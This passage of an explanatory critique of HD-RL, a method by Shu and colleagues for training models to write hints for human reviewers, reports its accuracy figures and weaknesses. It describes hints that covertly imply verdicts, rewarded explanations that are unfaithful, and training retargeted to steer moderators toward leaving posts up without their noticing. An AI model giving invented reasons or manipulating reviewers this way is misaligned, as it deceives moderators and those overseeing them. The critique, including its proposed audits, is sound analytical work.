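The 8.6-point lead over the next-best version is good evidence that real human decisions improved the training. The volunteers in step 3 were right 51.3% of the time, but a comparison with them is less reliable because they saw different texts.

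No group worked without hints, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained hints are better than none. The original hints may even have made the volunteers less accurate. Volunteers who saw them were right about only 41.2% of the AI-written texts, which is worse than guessing, and the hints often pointed to signs of human writing even when an AI had written the text. Some of the apparent gain may come from removing these misleading hints.

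The trained hints may also imply a verdict. In the paper's examples, hints for human-written posts mention "grammatical awkwardness", while those for AI-written posts mention "carefully balanced disclaimers". A reader could guess from such phrases whether a human or an AI wrote the post, without examining the text. Training that rewards only correct decisions does not discourage this. Researchers could check by showing people the hints alone. If they did about as well without the text, the hints would in effect be recommendations.

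Telling reviewers the model's verdict might have worked better. The version trained to reach correct verdicts itself was right 85.7% of the time, so someone who simply accepted its verdicts would have scored about 22 percentage points higher than readers of the best hints. Shu and colleagues withheld verdicts to avoid anchoring people, which makes sense if an employer wants an independent human judgement, but in this task it probably made reviewers much less accurate.

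HD-RL rewards useful explanations even if they are unfaithful. If a moderation company used it to explain recommendations, an invented reason would get the same reward as the real one whenever both led the moderator to the right decision. The company would still need separate tests to find out what caused the recommendation.

The method also needs training cases with known right answers. Collecting decisions would be easy, since 16 moderators working at the Snapchat pace make more than 21,263 in a day. Establishing the right verdict for each case would be harder, especially for disputed posts. If the company used its moderators' past verdicts instead, the training would reward explanations that lead staff to repeat old mistakes.

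The same training could steer moderators towards any verdict. A company that wanted fewer removals could replace the right answer *y* with "leave it up" for every post, and the model would learn which explanations persuade moderators to do that. Shu and colleagues cite two earlier projects that chose or altered explanations to move people towards a target decision. Moderators might not notice the steering, because each explanation could cite real details from the post. An outside auditor could check for it by giving moderators posts with known answers, with and without the explanations, and counting wrongful removals and missed threats separately.
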